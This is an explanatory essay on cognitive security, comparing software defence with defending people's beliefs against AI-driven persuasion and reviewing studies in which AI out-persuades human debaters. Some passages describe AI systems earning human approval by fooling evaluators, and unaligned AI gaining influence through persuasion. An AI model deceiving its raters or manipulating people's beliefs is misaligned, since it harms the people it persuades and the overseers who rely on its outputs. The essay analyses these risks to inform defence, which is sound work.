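# Defending human beliefs against AI: which lessons from computer security transfer

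## Terms and history: attacks on software and attacks on minds

Cognitive security is the protection of people's ability to form beliefs and make decisions without being manipulated. The name comes from computer security, which protects computers and their data from misuse. The term spread first among military researchers. People working on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have since adopted it because AI systems can now hold persuasive conversations with millions of people at once.

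Computer security has decades of experience defending complicated, faulty systems against intelligent opponents, and a mind is also a complicated, faulty system with such opponents. But a computer's owner can repair it, copy it, disconnect it from the network or attack it on purpose to see what breaks, and almost none of this is possible with a person. How far the methods carry over therefore depends on the method and on exactly what its terms mean.

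### A web server and a press release

Around the year 2000, many websites ran on Microsoft's Internet Information Server, a program that sends files to anyone who requests them over the internet. Its designers meant it to send files from only one folder, so it refused any request containing the characters that mean "go up one folder". But it made this check before translating some unusual ways of writing a character in Unicode, the standard that gives every letter and symbol a number. An attacker who wrote the slash in one of these ways got past the check. The server then translated the slash, went outside its folder and ran a program of the attacker's choosing. Cybenko, Giani and Thompson (2003), in *Cognitive Hacking*, use this attack as their example of one that happens entirely inside the machine. The attacker could gain full control of the server and download customers' credit card numbers.

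The mistake of checking before translating is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a system that an attacker can use. The oddly written request is an *exploit*, a way of using the vulnerability. Microsoft's correction is a *patch*, a change that removes the vulnerability. Once an owner installs it, the exploit permanently stops working on that machine. The owner could also have run the server in a *sandbox*, a closed environment in which something untrusted can run without affecting the rest, so that a successful attacker could not have reached the credit card files. Another option was *red-teaming*, which means hiring people to attack the server and report what they find. The server's *attack surface* is all the points at which an attacker can reach it, here every kind of request that it accepts from strangers.

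The Emulex hoax of August 2000 was an attack on people. On a Friday morning, 23-year-old Mark Jakob put out a false press release through the distributor Internet Wire. According to the release, the technology company Emulex was about to restate a quarterly profit as a loss, its chief executive had resigned, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating. Business news services repeated the claims without checking them. Emulex shares fell from $113 to $43, which wiped out more than $2.5 billion of the company's value, before trading stopped about an hour later. The price had almost recovered by the end of the day, but more than three million shares had changed hands at the low prices.

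Every computer involved did what its designers intended. The vulnerability may have been the news services' habit of republishing press releases without phoning the company, which a new rule can fix. It may also have been investors' readiness to sell on bad news, but it is much less clear that this is a flaw, since most press releases are genuine and an investor who waited for proof each time would usually lose by it. Ginis and Klein argue in an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard* that it is hard to say what counts as exploiting human cognition because, unlike software, it has no intended function. They add that people often never notice an attack on their beliefs, because they find a justification for the new belief afterwards. The Emulex hoax was discovered within hours, but its effect was visible in the share price and the company had every reason to deny the story.

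### How security researchers came to minds

Deceiving people to get into a system, or to get money, is much older than the internet, and security practitioners call it *social engineering*. The attempt to fit it into a theory of attacks on computers began in the 1990s. *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches* (Thompson and Guillory, 2025) traces this attempt to *The Mesh and the Net* (Libicki, 1994), a paper on future warfare from the National Defense University in Washington. Martin Libicki divided attacks on computer networks into physical, syntactic and semantic ones. Physical attacks damage hardware. Syntactic attacks, such as viruses, worms and the Unicode trick, disrupt software. Semantic attacks leave the hardware and software working but feed the system misleading information, so that whoever relies on it makes bad decisions.

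That "whoever" need not be human. Cybenko and colleagues read Libicki as thinking of misinformation inserted into exchanges between software agents. The security writer Bruce Schneier applied the term to people, defining semantic attacks as those that target "the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content". Semantic attacks remained a side issue for some years. *Hacker Warfare*, a 1995 National Defense University text, lists all three levels but concentrates on the syntactic one.

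The first sustained work on it was the Semantic Hacking Project, which George Cybenko led at Dartmouth College from 2001 to 2003. The usual account of computer security at the time, which went back to Carl Landwehr in 1981, listed three threats: unauthorised disclosure, modification and withholding of information. The Dartmouth group thought that cases like Emulex fitted this list badly, and proposed the term *cognitive hacking* for attacks that succeed only if a human user changes their behaviour. They formally defined it as gaining access to a computer system to bring about that change, but immediately extended it to web fraud and propaganda that involve no break-in. They admitted that this made it difficult to distinguish cognitive hacking from advertising.

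One of the project's cases was a stock fraud from 1999. Three people bought shares in NEI Webworld, a defunct company, for between 5 and 17 cents each, then posted more than 500 messages on internet message boards, under many names, claiming that a buyout was near. The price reached $15 within a day and they made $364,000. According to Thompson and Guillory, several of the project's seven countermeasures might have exposed the scheme. Analysis of writing style could have shown that a few people had written hundreds of posts, a model of normal price movements would have flagged the jump, and reputation scores would have given low ratings to unknown users making bold claims. This is a judgement made in hindsight, since the project built a working prototype of only one countermeasure. All seven work on the message, its source or the pattern of messages, and none tries to change the reader.

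The phrase "cognitive security" reached national security circles in 2017, when Rand Waltzman used it in testimony to the US Congress. A NATO publication on "cognitive warfare" followed in 2021, and the military use has kept widening. Giordano's *Substrate Vulnerability*, a lecture announced by the National Defense University in May 2026, counts brain tissue itself among the targets and considers biological weapons as well as messages.

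### What needs protecting

These groups use "cognitive security" to mean different things. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the definitions in use. The military definitions are mostly about protecting a process. The research lab at West Point, the US Army's academy, for example, defines cognitive security as maintaining rational decision-making under adversarial conditions. Ask and colleagues (2025), whom the review quotes, instead define it as the state of having "trusted boundaries protecting cognitive assets" against any unauthorised influence or access. Those assets may belong to a person, an animal or a machine.

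Allred's group found such definitions too thin to measure anything with. *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*, a later paper by Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026), defines cognitive security by results, as the extent to which people rely on true and helpful information, over other information, to reach judgements and decisions that fit the truth. The word "helpful" excludes true statements chosen to mislead. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2026) gives a fourth definition in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*: people's ability to maintain control over their beliefs and actions.

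Someone might talk to a chatbot every evening for company and, after some months, come to share its opinions. West Point's definition hardly applies, since there is no adversary. Under the boundary definition, nothing has gone wrong either, because the person invited the influence. Under the outcome definition, whether something has gone wrong depends on whether the opinions are true. Under Steinhardt's, it depends on whether the person is still in control, which seems closest to what worries people about the case. But parents, friends and advertisers have shaped everyone's beliefs, so control is a matter of degree, and the definition does not specify how much is enough.

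Steinhardt expects the problem to grow. He says AI systems already match people at persuasion on political issues and improve with further training for persuasiveness, so they could become more persuasive than they are now. He has also argued that a system that learns from human approval can sometimes earn it by fooling the people who give it, and that more capable systems are better at fooling them. Scale adds to the problem, since by his calculation 2.5 billion messages of ten words each equal about 4,500 years of talk for one person. Governments that want to control citizens, developers who want people to keep using their products, and advertisers who want sales also have motives to use AI for persuasion.

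He grants that most of the harm so far falls on people who were already vulnerable, such as children, the elderly and the mentally ill. But he also cites an ordinary finance employee at the engineering firm Arup, who wired $25.6 million to scammers after a video call with faked colleagues. From such cases he infers that more people will become vulnerable, in the worst case everyone. His argument from motives is the strongest part of his case, since nobody doubts that the motives exist. His forecast that more people will become vulnerable rests on a few striking cases, which cannot show how fast this is happening.

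### Persuasion and manipulation

Defining cognitive security as protection from manipulation avoids some of the problems with "control", but the definition then depends heavily on what "manipulation" means. *Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving, pressuring or bypassing a person's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) explains that philosophers disagree about which of these three is the defining feature, and their accounts classify cases differently.

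Suppose a surgeon wants a patient to agree to an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die, so the surgeon uses the first wording. The statement is true and the surgeon applies no pressure, but the wording influences the patient without the patient noticing, so anyone who thinks of manipulation as hidden influence should call this manipulation. A common defence is that the surgeon had to use some wording. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a man on a packed subway train cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

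Suppose a smoker who already knows the risks sees a photograph of a diseased lung on the packet. The picture adds no information and works through fear or disgust. If manipulation means influence by non-rational means, the health warning is manipulative, and so is asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do, which few people accept. Under the hidden-influence account, the warning is not manipulative, since nothing about the photograph is hidden. But under that account a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't being manipulative either, and nagging is a standard example of manipulation.

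If we defend the appeal to reason by calling fear of cancer a *reasonable* response to smoking, we have to say which emotions are reasonable responses to what. That is nearly the question the test was supposed to answer. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has concluded that no set of conditions will define manipulation and that influences only resemble the clear cases to varying degrees. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wants a legal right not to be manipulated, thinks an approximate definition is enough for a law.

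An approximate definition of manipulation is a problem for anyone building a filter. A server can refuse every request that leads out of its folder because it can check this from the request alone. But whether a message is manipulative may depend on what the sender intends and what the reader already knows, which a filter can't read in the message. A defender can do better by looking for narrower problems, such as a false identity or a false statement of fact.

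### The balance between attack and defence

Even a defence that works may cost too much. The *offence-defence balance* is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker, and it concerns the next dollar on each side, not the totals. With made-up numbers:

- Attacker: $1,000 more on fraudulent messages raises victims' losses by $5,000.
- Defender: $3,000 more on screening lowers victims' losses by $5,000.

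The ratio is 3,000 to 1,000, or 3, and anything above 1 favours the attacker. If L is the loss when the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, the ratio is −(∂L/∂A)/(∂L/∂D). This is how much more the defender must spend, per small unit of extra attacker spending, to keep L constant. At a ratio of 3, a defender with ten times the attacker's budget can still keep up, but every round of escalation is expensive.

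The ratio can also change as both sides spend more, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, and the defender patches every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use about 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws. As both sides invest more in searching, this number first rises from 9 (p = 0.1) to 25 (p = 0.5), which helps the attacker. It then falls back to 9 (p = 0.9), which helps the defender, who has by then patched about 90 of the flaws.

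A good outcome for defenders requires that the number of flaws be limited and that each one found can be patched. It is not obvious that human minds meet either condition. This is one reason to doubt that Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption holds for persuasion. The assumption is that humans with aligned AI can copy any strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence.

### The mind drawn as a computer

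K. Melton's *Intro to Reality Pentesting* is the fullest current attempt to treat a person as a system with an attack surface. ("Pentesting" is short for penetration testing, a form of red-teaming.) Melton divides cognition into five layers, including the Sensory Interface, the NeuroCompiler and the Mind Kernel. The Sensory Interface takes in sights and sounds. It also exposes the person's voice, face and habits, which an attacker can record and imitate. The NeuroCompiler sorts what comes in as safe or threatening, familiar or new, before the person is aware of it. It is Melton's name for what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, or fast, automatic thinking. She places most successful attacks at this layer. The Mind Kernel holds beliefs, memories and identity. An operating system's kernel is the core that sets the rules for every other program. Similarly, an attacker who changes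 how a person judges evidence no longer has to change beliefs one at a time.

The other two layers extend beyond the individual. The Mesh is the set of assumptions that a group shares, and the Cultural Substrate is the slowly changing mythology of a whole civilisation. To show how an attack on the Mesh might work, Melton imagines an attacker who wants to shift an organisation's culture over 18 months. The attacker finds the five most trusted employees, shapes what they read and hear, and lets everyone else follow them. She gives no instance of anyone having done this.

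Schneier (2026) recommended the essay in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* on 1 April, calling the taxonomy compelling and writing that he had never heard cognition described this way. Some commenters were less impressed. One pointed out that Melton is not a neurologist, and another objected that the essay relies too heavily on comparing the brain to a computer.

Melton supports the claim that attackers can bypass conscious thought with the example of reflexes and startle responses, in which the body acts before the person has thought. But reflexes are not beliefs, and the essay gives no comparable evidence that attackers can implant beliefs this way. The word "kernel" also suggests a single store that holds beliefs, memories and identity behind one level of access, and neuroscience has found no such store. Allred and colleagues' model is much narrower but easier to test. It treats judgement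 as updating probabilities with limited attention, and it reproduces people's measured tendency to find a statement truer the more often they meet it, accounting for 86% of the variation in the data. Melton's layers make no numerical predictions to test, so they are more useful as a checklist of places where influence can enter.

Melton acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A penetration tester works with written permission from the system's owner and need not warn every user. Nobody can give permission to test another person's mind, and warning that person may spoil the test. Simulated people might stand in for real ones, but a good simulation would also be useful to attackers. A computer can log what changed and when, but a person with a harmful false belief may be unable to find out whether it came from an operation, years of ambient noise or their own thinking. An administrator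 can patch thousands of machines overnight, while a comparable repair to a person may require new habits, different reading and different company, which no one else can put in place for them.

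## Why being unable to modify people matters for defence

An attacker and a defender who search the same program are looking for the same flaws, the attacker to exploit them and the defender to patch them. A defender who could find flaws but not patch them would gain little from the search, while the attacker would gain as much as before. Defenders of minds seem to be in roughly this position, which is the main reason for thinking that minds are harder to defend than computers. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

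1. Defending computers depends on changing the computers.
2. Nobody can change people in most of the ways that defence would require.
3. AI speeds up the search for ways to influence people.
4. So, as AI improves, the offence-defence balance for beliefs shifts towards the attacker.

The argument can hold even if AI is no more persuasive than the best human persuaders. A system that tries more approaches on more people and keeps the ones that work would be enough, provided that people's resistance does not improve as quickly.

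### How much computer defence depends on repair

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how the Firefox team used AI models to search the browser for flaws. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker knows about it.) Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview. Attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one flaw and could spend months of expert work looking for it. Mozilla expects that advantage to end as searching becomes cheap. Firefox has a modular design that humans can reason about, so Mozilla thinks its flaws are finite and that defenders can now find them all.

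Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Anthropic also expects defenders to gain more in the long run, because they can fix bugs before new code ships, though attackers may be ahead at first. Schneier (2025), in *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, had endorsed a forecast that attackers would lead for three to five years, after which defenders' knowledge of their own systems would let them make repairs faster. All these forecasts assume that defenders can repair what they are defending. If they couldn't, there would be little reason to expect easier bug-finding to help them.

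But much software goes unrepaired. Under Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, the company reports flaws to open-source maintainers and lists them in a public ledger. The security firm VulnCheck critically reviewed that ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 217 of the remaining 5,276 flaws were marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had not yet reported the other 193. The number of fixes had risen by only 15 in two months.

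The figure of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher count. The dashboard lists 629 flaws that maintainers have patched (Anthropic, 2026), only about one in eight of the 5,087 Anthropic has reported. Some of the rest are false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Even where a patch exists, users may not have installed it.

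Delays in fixing software narrow the difference between computers, which get repaired, and people, who don't. But much of the delay comes from a shortage of skilled labour. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Money can ease that shortage, and Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws by having a team work around the clock. It is much less clear how money could make a population less willing to believe a friendly stranger.

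### What a defender can do to a server and to a person

Suppose a company discovers on the same morning that an intruder controls its mail server and that one of its accountants, Ana, has spent three months writing to a fraudster posing as a friendly supplier.

The administrator can close the intruder's way in by patching the server. Ana's colleagues can tell her about the supplier, and she may well believe them within minutes, but this corrects only one false belief. She is still vulnerable because she readily trusts someone who has been pleasant and reliable for three months, and she needs that readiness to deal with honest suppliers. Training is the nearest thing to a patch. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions a randomised trial with 151 participants in which a short lesson improved resistance by 7.9% overall, which is useful but leaves most of the problem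 in place.

The administrator can also restore the server from a backup made before the break-in, but there is no backup of Ana. If she kept notes, she can read what she thought of the supplier in the spring, but reading an old opinion does not restore it. Psychologists have often found that a false claim keeps affecting people's reasoning after they have accepted a correction, which they call the continued influence effect. A true rollback would also erase everything else Ana had learned in those three months.

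To find out what else is wrong, the administrator can copy the server, attack the copy in a hundred ways and delete it afterwards. The company can't copy Ana, so it would have to test on volunteers or simulated people, and because people differ, a trick that fails on them may still work on her. Attackers can test more easily, by sending different versions of a message to different people and keeping whichever gets more replies. Ginis and Klein compare this to cracking a password by trying endless combinations. It works for attackers because they need only a good average over many people and lose almost nothing when a message fails, whereas the company wants to know whether one particular person will hold out.

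Sandboxing is a little closer to something people do. Firefox runs each website in a separate process, so a hostile page has to break out of its sandbox before it can affect anything else. A judge asks for something similar when telling jurors to disregard evidence they have already heard, but experiments with mock jurors suggest that the evidence often influences them anyway. A person's actions are easier to contain than their beliefs. If every payment needs a second signature, for example, Ana can be wrong about the supplier without losing the company money.

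Logs help in both cases, but they record less in Ana's. Her mailbox still holds every message from the fraudster, but it doesn't record how those messages changed her beliefs. Ginis and Klein suggest that people track changes in their own beliefs over time. Such a diary might show that Ana began to trust the supplier in June, but it would not show that she was wrong to do so, since she would have written the same entries about an honest supplier.

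Formal proof is the strongest assurance available for software. For example, seL4, a small operating-system kernel, has a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification, assuming the hardware works as described. Such a proof requires a precise specification and access to all of the code, and we have neither for a person. The company could prove, for example, that its payment system never sends a transfer without two approvals. It can therefore protect its money from the effects of Ana's false beliefs much better than it can prevent her from forming them.

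### One channel for learning and manipulation

A computer can keep its repairs separate from everything else it receives. The maker signs each update with a secret cryptographic key, and the computer installs the update only if the signature is valid. A web page can contain any text without being installed as an update. In an emergency, the administrator can block all other traffic and still let the repairs through.

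Ana has no separate channel of this kind. Her colleague's warning and the fraudster's reassurance both reach her as words, and she uses the same judgement on both. If she stopped listening to anyone who might change her mind, she would be safe from the fraudster, but she would also miss the warning and stop learning about new tax rules, her own mistakes and her children's problems. Closing the channel completely is therefore impractical, and closing it partly requires someone to decide which messages are manipulative, which is the problem defenders started with.

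The ability to update computers remotely also gives attackers a way in. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The update carried a genuine signature, so the customers' computers accepted it. Human minds have no remote update mechanism that an attacker could capture. A broadcast can reach millions of people, but each listener still decides what to make of it.

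The difficulty of changing people hinders defenders more than attackers, because the two sides need different changes. The fraudster needs Ana to hold one false belief long enough to make one payment, while the company needs her to reject that belief and all others like it, for years, and still accept true ones. People change their minds constantly, which is compatible with attackers having the advantage. Ginis and Klein cite studies in which conversations with language models led people away from conspiracy theories with lasting effect, but add that the same systems can lead people into such theories. These studies show that defenders can repair particular beliefs, but a person who gives up one conspiracy theory may be just as open to the next.

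### How much AI speeds up the search

The acceleration is easy to see in software. According to Anthropic, language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The evidence about minds is less direct. The basic reason for expecting an acceleration there is that an attacker's success is easy to measure. A learning system can improve by tracking whether the target clicked, paid or changed an answer in a survey. But a system that learns to defend people needs examples labelled "manipulated" and "rightly convinced", and people disagree about the labels.

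Attackers get much better feedback on some attacks than on others. A fraudster learns within days whether a message brought in money. Someone trying to change a person's moral outlook may wait years for a result, and by then a marriage or a new job may have had more effect than any message. One reader of the online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects AI to surpass humans at mathematics and programming long before persuasion, partly because results in those fields are easier to verify. The reader adds that evolution has probably already made people good at persuasion, since it has long mattered to reproduction, but doubts this conclusion because language models already argue well in some settings. The premise that AI speeds up the search therefore seems safest for fraud and advertising, and most doubtful for people's deepest values.

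### How slow repair adds up

A rule about queues, which John Little proved in 1961, shows how much repair time matters. In a steady state, the average number of things waiting equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time each one waits. For vulnerabilities:

open flaws = flaws discovered per month × mean months to repair

If attackers discover ten new flaws a month and each takes three months to repair, 30 are open at any time. If each takes ten years, 1,200 are open. Three months is realistic for software. The ratings firm Moody's found in 2026 that exploited vulnerabilities typically take that long to patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The ten-year figure only illustrates how slowly habits of judgement might change.

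Now suppose AI raises the rate of discovery to 100 a month. Defenders of software can keep the number of open flaws at 30 by cutting repair time from three months to about nine days, which is hard but possible for urgent flaws. To keep the number at 1,200, defenders of minds have to cut repair time from ten years to one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2017 finding by Ablon and Bogart that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average, and that was before AI could help. The attacker can then use the exploit for roughly ten weeks if repair takes three months, and for almost ten years if repair takes ten years.

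The calculation exaggerates the difference in some ways. The figure of 1,200 applies only once the number of open flaws has levelled off. If every repair takes exactly ten years, the number after the first year is 120. An attacker may also need only one good exploit, and then 30 open flaws are nearly as bad as 1,200. Open flaws also don't necessarily lead to harm. VulnCheck counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and attackers had used two of them.

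It is also unclear how quickly new weaknesses in human minds are found. The Spanish Prisoner letter, in which a stranger asks for money to free a rich captive who will repay it many times over, worked in the nineteenth century and survives as email fraud. Nobody has repaired the weakness it exploits in more than a hundred years. That supports the claim that repair is slow, but it also suggests that swindlers found the main weaknesses long ago. If so, AI may add few new ones and mostly make the old ones easier to exploit in each person.

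Extending the simple model based on Garfinkel and Dafoe's work gives a rough estimate of how often repairs must fail before more searching only helps the attacker. The model assumed that every repair works. If a repair works only with probability r, about 100 × p × (1 − r × p) out of 100 flaws are usable, where p is again the chance that each side finds a given flaw.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Every repair works | Half of repairs work | One repair in ten works |
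|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 82 |

In this model, if half or fewer of the repairs work, the number of usable flaws keeps rising however far the search goes. So the argument holds even if people can be modified, provided that attempts to repair their weaknesses fail at least half the time. Software repairs can also fail this often. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading AI models write patches for six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. Few of the patches blocked every known attack without also changing how the program behaved. But skilled engineers can check such patches and try again the same day, while there is no equally quick way to tell whether a lesson has made someone harder to deceive.

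### Copying the attacker's strategy

Defenders might not need repair if they could match any influence the attacker gains. The idea has a precise version in games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as though playing second. Both players would then always win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

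*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies a looser form of this reasoning to the long-term future. Suppose that AI with goals of its own controls 1% of the world's resources, and that humans with aligned AI, which does what they want, control the other 99%. If every group of humans with 1% can copy whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence, humans should end up with about 99% of the influence. They can gather things like money, knowledge and allies without adopting the AI's goals, and use them later for whatever they decide they want. Christiano's list of ways this assumption could fail includes two that work by persuasion.

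He calls one of them "persuasion as fragility". Say that Ana has an aligned AI that manages her savings according to her wishes. An opponent can persuade Ana that she wants to give the savings away, and the AI will then faithfully transfer them, so the opponent doesn't have to outwit the AI. Ana's side can't use the same attack against an unaligned AI with a fixed goal, because there is no person whose wishes it follows. She could tell her AI to follow only the wishes she had on 1 January, but then it would also ignore any changes of mind she had for good reasons. This is the missing rollback again, with much more at stake, because a mistaken person can do more with a capable AI than alone.

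The other failure, "asymmetric persuasion", can occur even if both sides have equally good AI, because some values may be easier to persuade people to adopt. Suppose that two groups each hold a thousand conversations, and the first wins 50 supporters while the second wins 20, because the second group's values are complicated and it admits to doubts about them. The second group can copy the first group's methods exactly and still fall behind. It could catch up by adopting simpler values, but then it would no longer be gaining influence for its original values. The asymmetry could also favour good values, if true and humane ideas are easier to defend in a long conversation, but the structure of the problem doesn't determine which values have the advantage.

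Christiano suggests that people could guard against manipulation by restricting their contact with others to carefully controlled settings, much as a company might accept messages only from approved sources. He recognises that this would be a major sacrifice. Most people would accept physical protection from something dangerous much more readily than they would give up talking freely to other people. They would also lose the disagreements through which they find out that they are wrong. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Future of Cognitive Security as the new SIXTH Domain Battleground* warns of a similar danger for whole countries, where very restrictive protection can undermine the open society it is supposed to preserve. Christiano's suggestion shows that a defence exists, but if most people would refuse to use it, the strategy-stealing assumption still fails in practice.

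### People notice and react

A server with an unpatched flaw will accept the same malicious request a thousand times, while a person who has lost money to a false supplier will probably check the next one and warn a few friends. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* begins with a friend's similar objection that humans adapt to new exploits and even to strange events they can't explain, and that societies push back against anyone who gains power too quickly. In the Emulex hoax, for example, the company denied the false story, and the denial spread through the same channels as the lie. The share price recovered most of its fall the same day, although nobody had retrained investors.

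This is a serious objection, because some beliefs can be repaired within hours. It is weaker against the claim about vulnerabilities, since investors were presumably just as ready to sell on bad news the following week. Quick repair also depends on someone noticing the problem, and a slow change in what people think of a minority or a foreign country may have no opponent as motivated as Emulex was.

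The essay replies that individuals have taken over whole societies despite this resistance. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon faced people who could notice and react, yet they still gained enough power to command armies and industries. An AI could support many ambitious people at once and give more help to those who made progress. The essay also cites people who developed delusions in conversation with chatbots and then damaged their lives, though it grants that these people are probably more mentally ill than average.

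The historical cases show that social resistance can fail, but they don't show how often, because we remember the few who succeeded and have forgotten most of those who failed. The idea of supporting many people at once is weaker than it sounds. If each of 100 candidates had an independent 1% chance of taking power, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. But the attempts would not be independent, because the first few failures would put everyone on guard against the rest, which is the reaction the friend described.

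Warnings protect people better when frauds change slowly. If a new kind of fraud lasts for years, word of mouth can reach most potential victims before the fraud does. If AI produces a new variant every day, a warning about yesterday's version helps only to the extent that people can see what the two have in common. People may respond by distrusting everything that looks similar, which can also harm them. For example, someone who has learned to hang up on every caller claiming to be from the bank will also hang up when the bank rings to say that a thief is emptying the account.

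## How persuasive AI systems are, as measured

In typed conversations between strangers, AI is now more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The team registered each experiment's plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

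### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to rely on information. Nobody told participants which they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. An effect of 5 points means that average agreement after the chat was 5 points higher than in the control group, not that 5% of people changed sides.

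| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | A four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

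The researchers tried hard to give the human persuaders a fair chance against the AI. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 tournament entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the issues. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 similar conversations. The best persuader in each group except the random laypeople won £1,000.

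The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. The highest of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

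All these persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A doctor, a friend or a good salesman might do better, and so might anyone who could speak aloud.

### Speed and the number of claims

The elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers also tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way, which makes speed limits an interesting candidate for a protective rule.

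Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. This evidence is weaker than the speed result, because 13 groups is not many and nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. The slowed AI also wrote shorter messages and made people wait, and either might affect persuasion for reasons unrelated to the number of claims.

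Listeners were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with the listener's feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Listeners had little reason to check, since being wrong about a policy had no consequences for them. But few people check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, even when being wrong does have consequences.

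Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain and 707 political issues. Instructing models to use facts and evidence had a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, were less effective than the plain instruction.

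Training for persuasion also helped. The researchers built a second model to predict how far each possible reply would change the listener's mind, had the persuading model draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small, freely downloadable model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Using ten times more computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Persuasive AI is therefore unlikely to remain limited to a few large companies that a government could regulate.

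The most persuasive settings were also less accurate. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing claims quickly rather than a cause of the persuasion, since one large model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. This slightly eases Christiano's worry about asymmetric persuasion, because a defender who sticks to the truth may not be much less convincing. But the defender has to check the claims first, and a careless attacker can skip that step.

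### From opinions to actions

A fraudster like Ana's wants a payment more than a change of opinion. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

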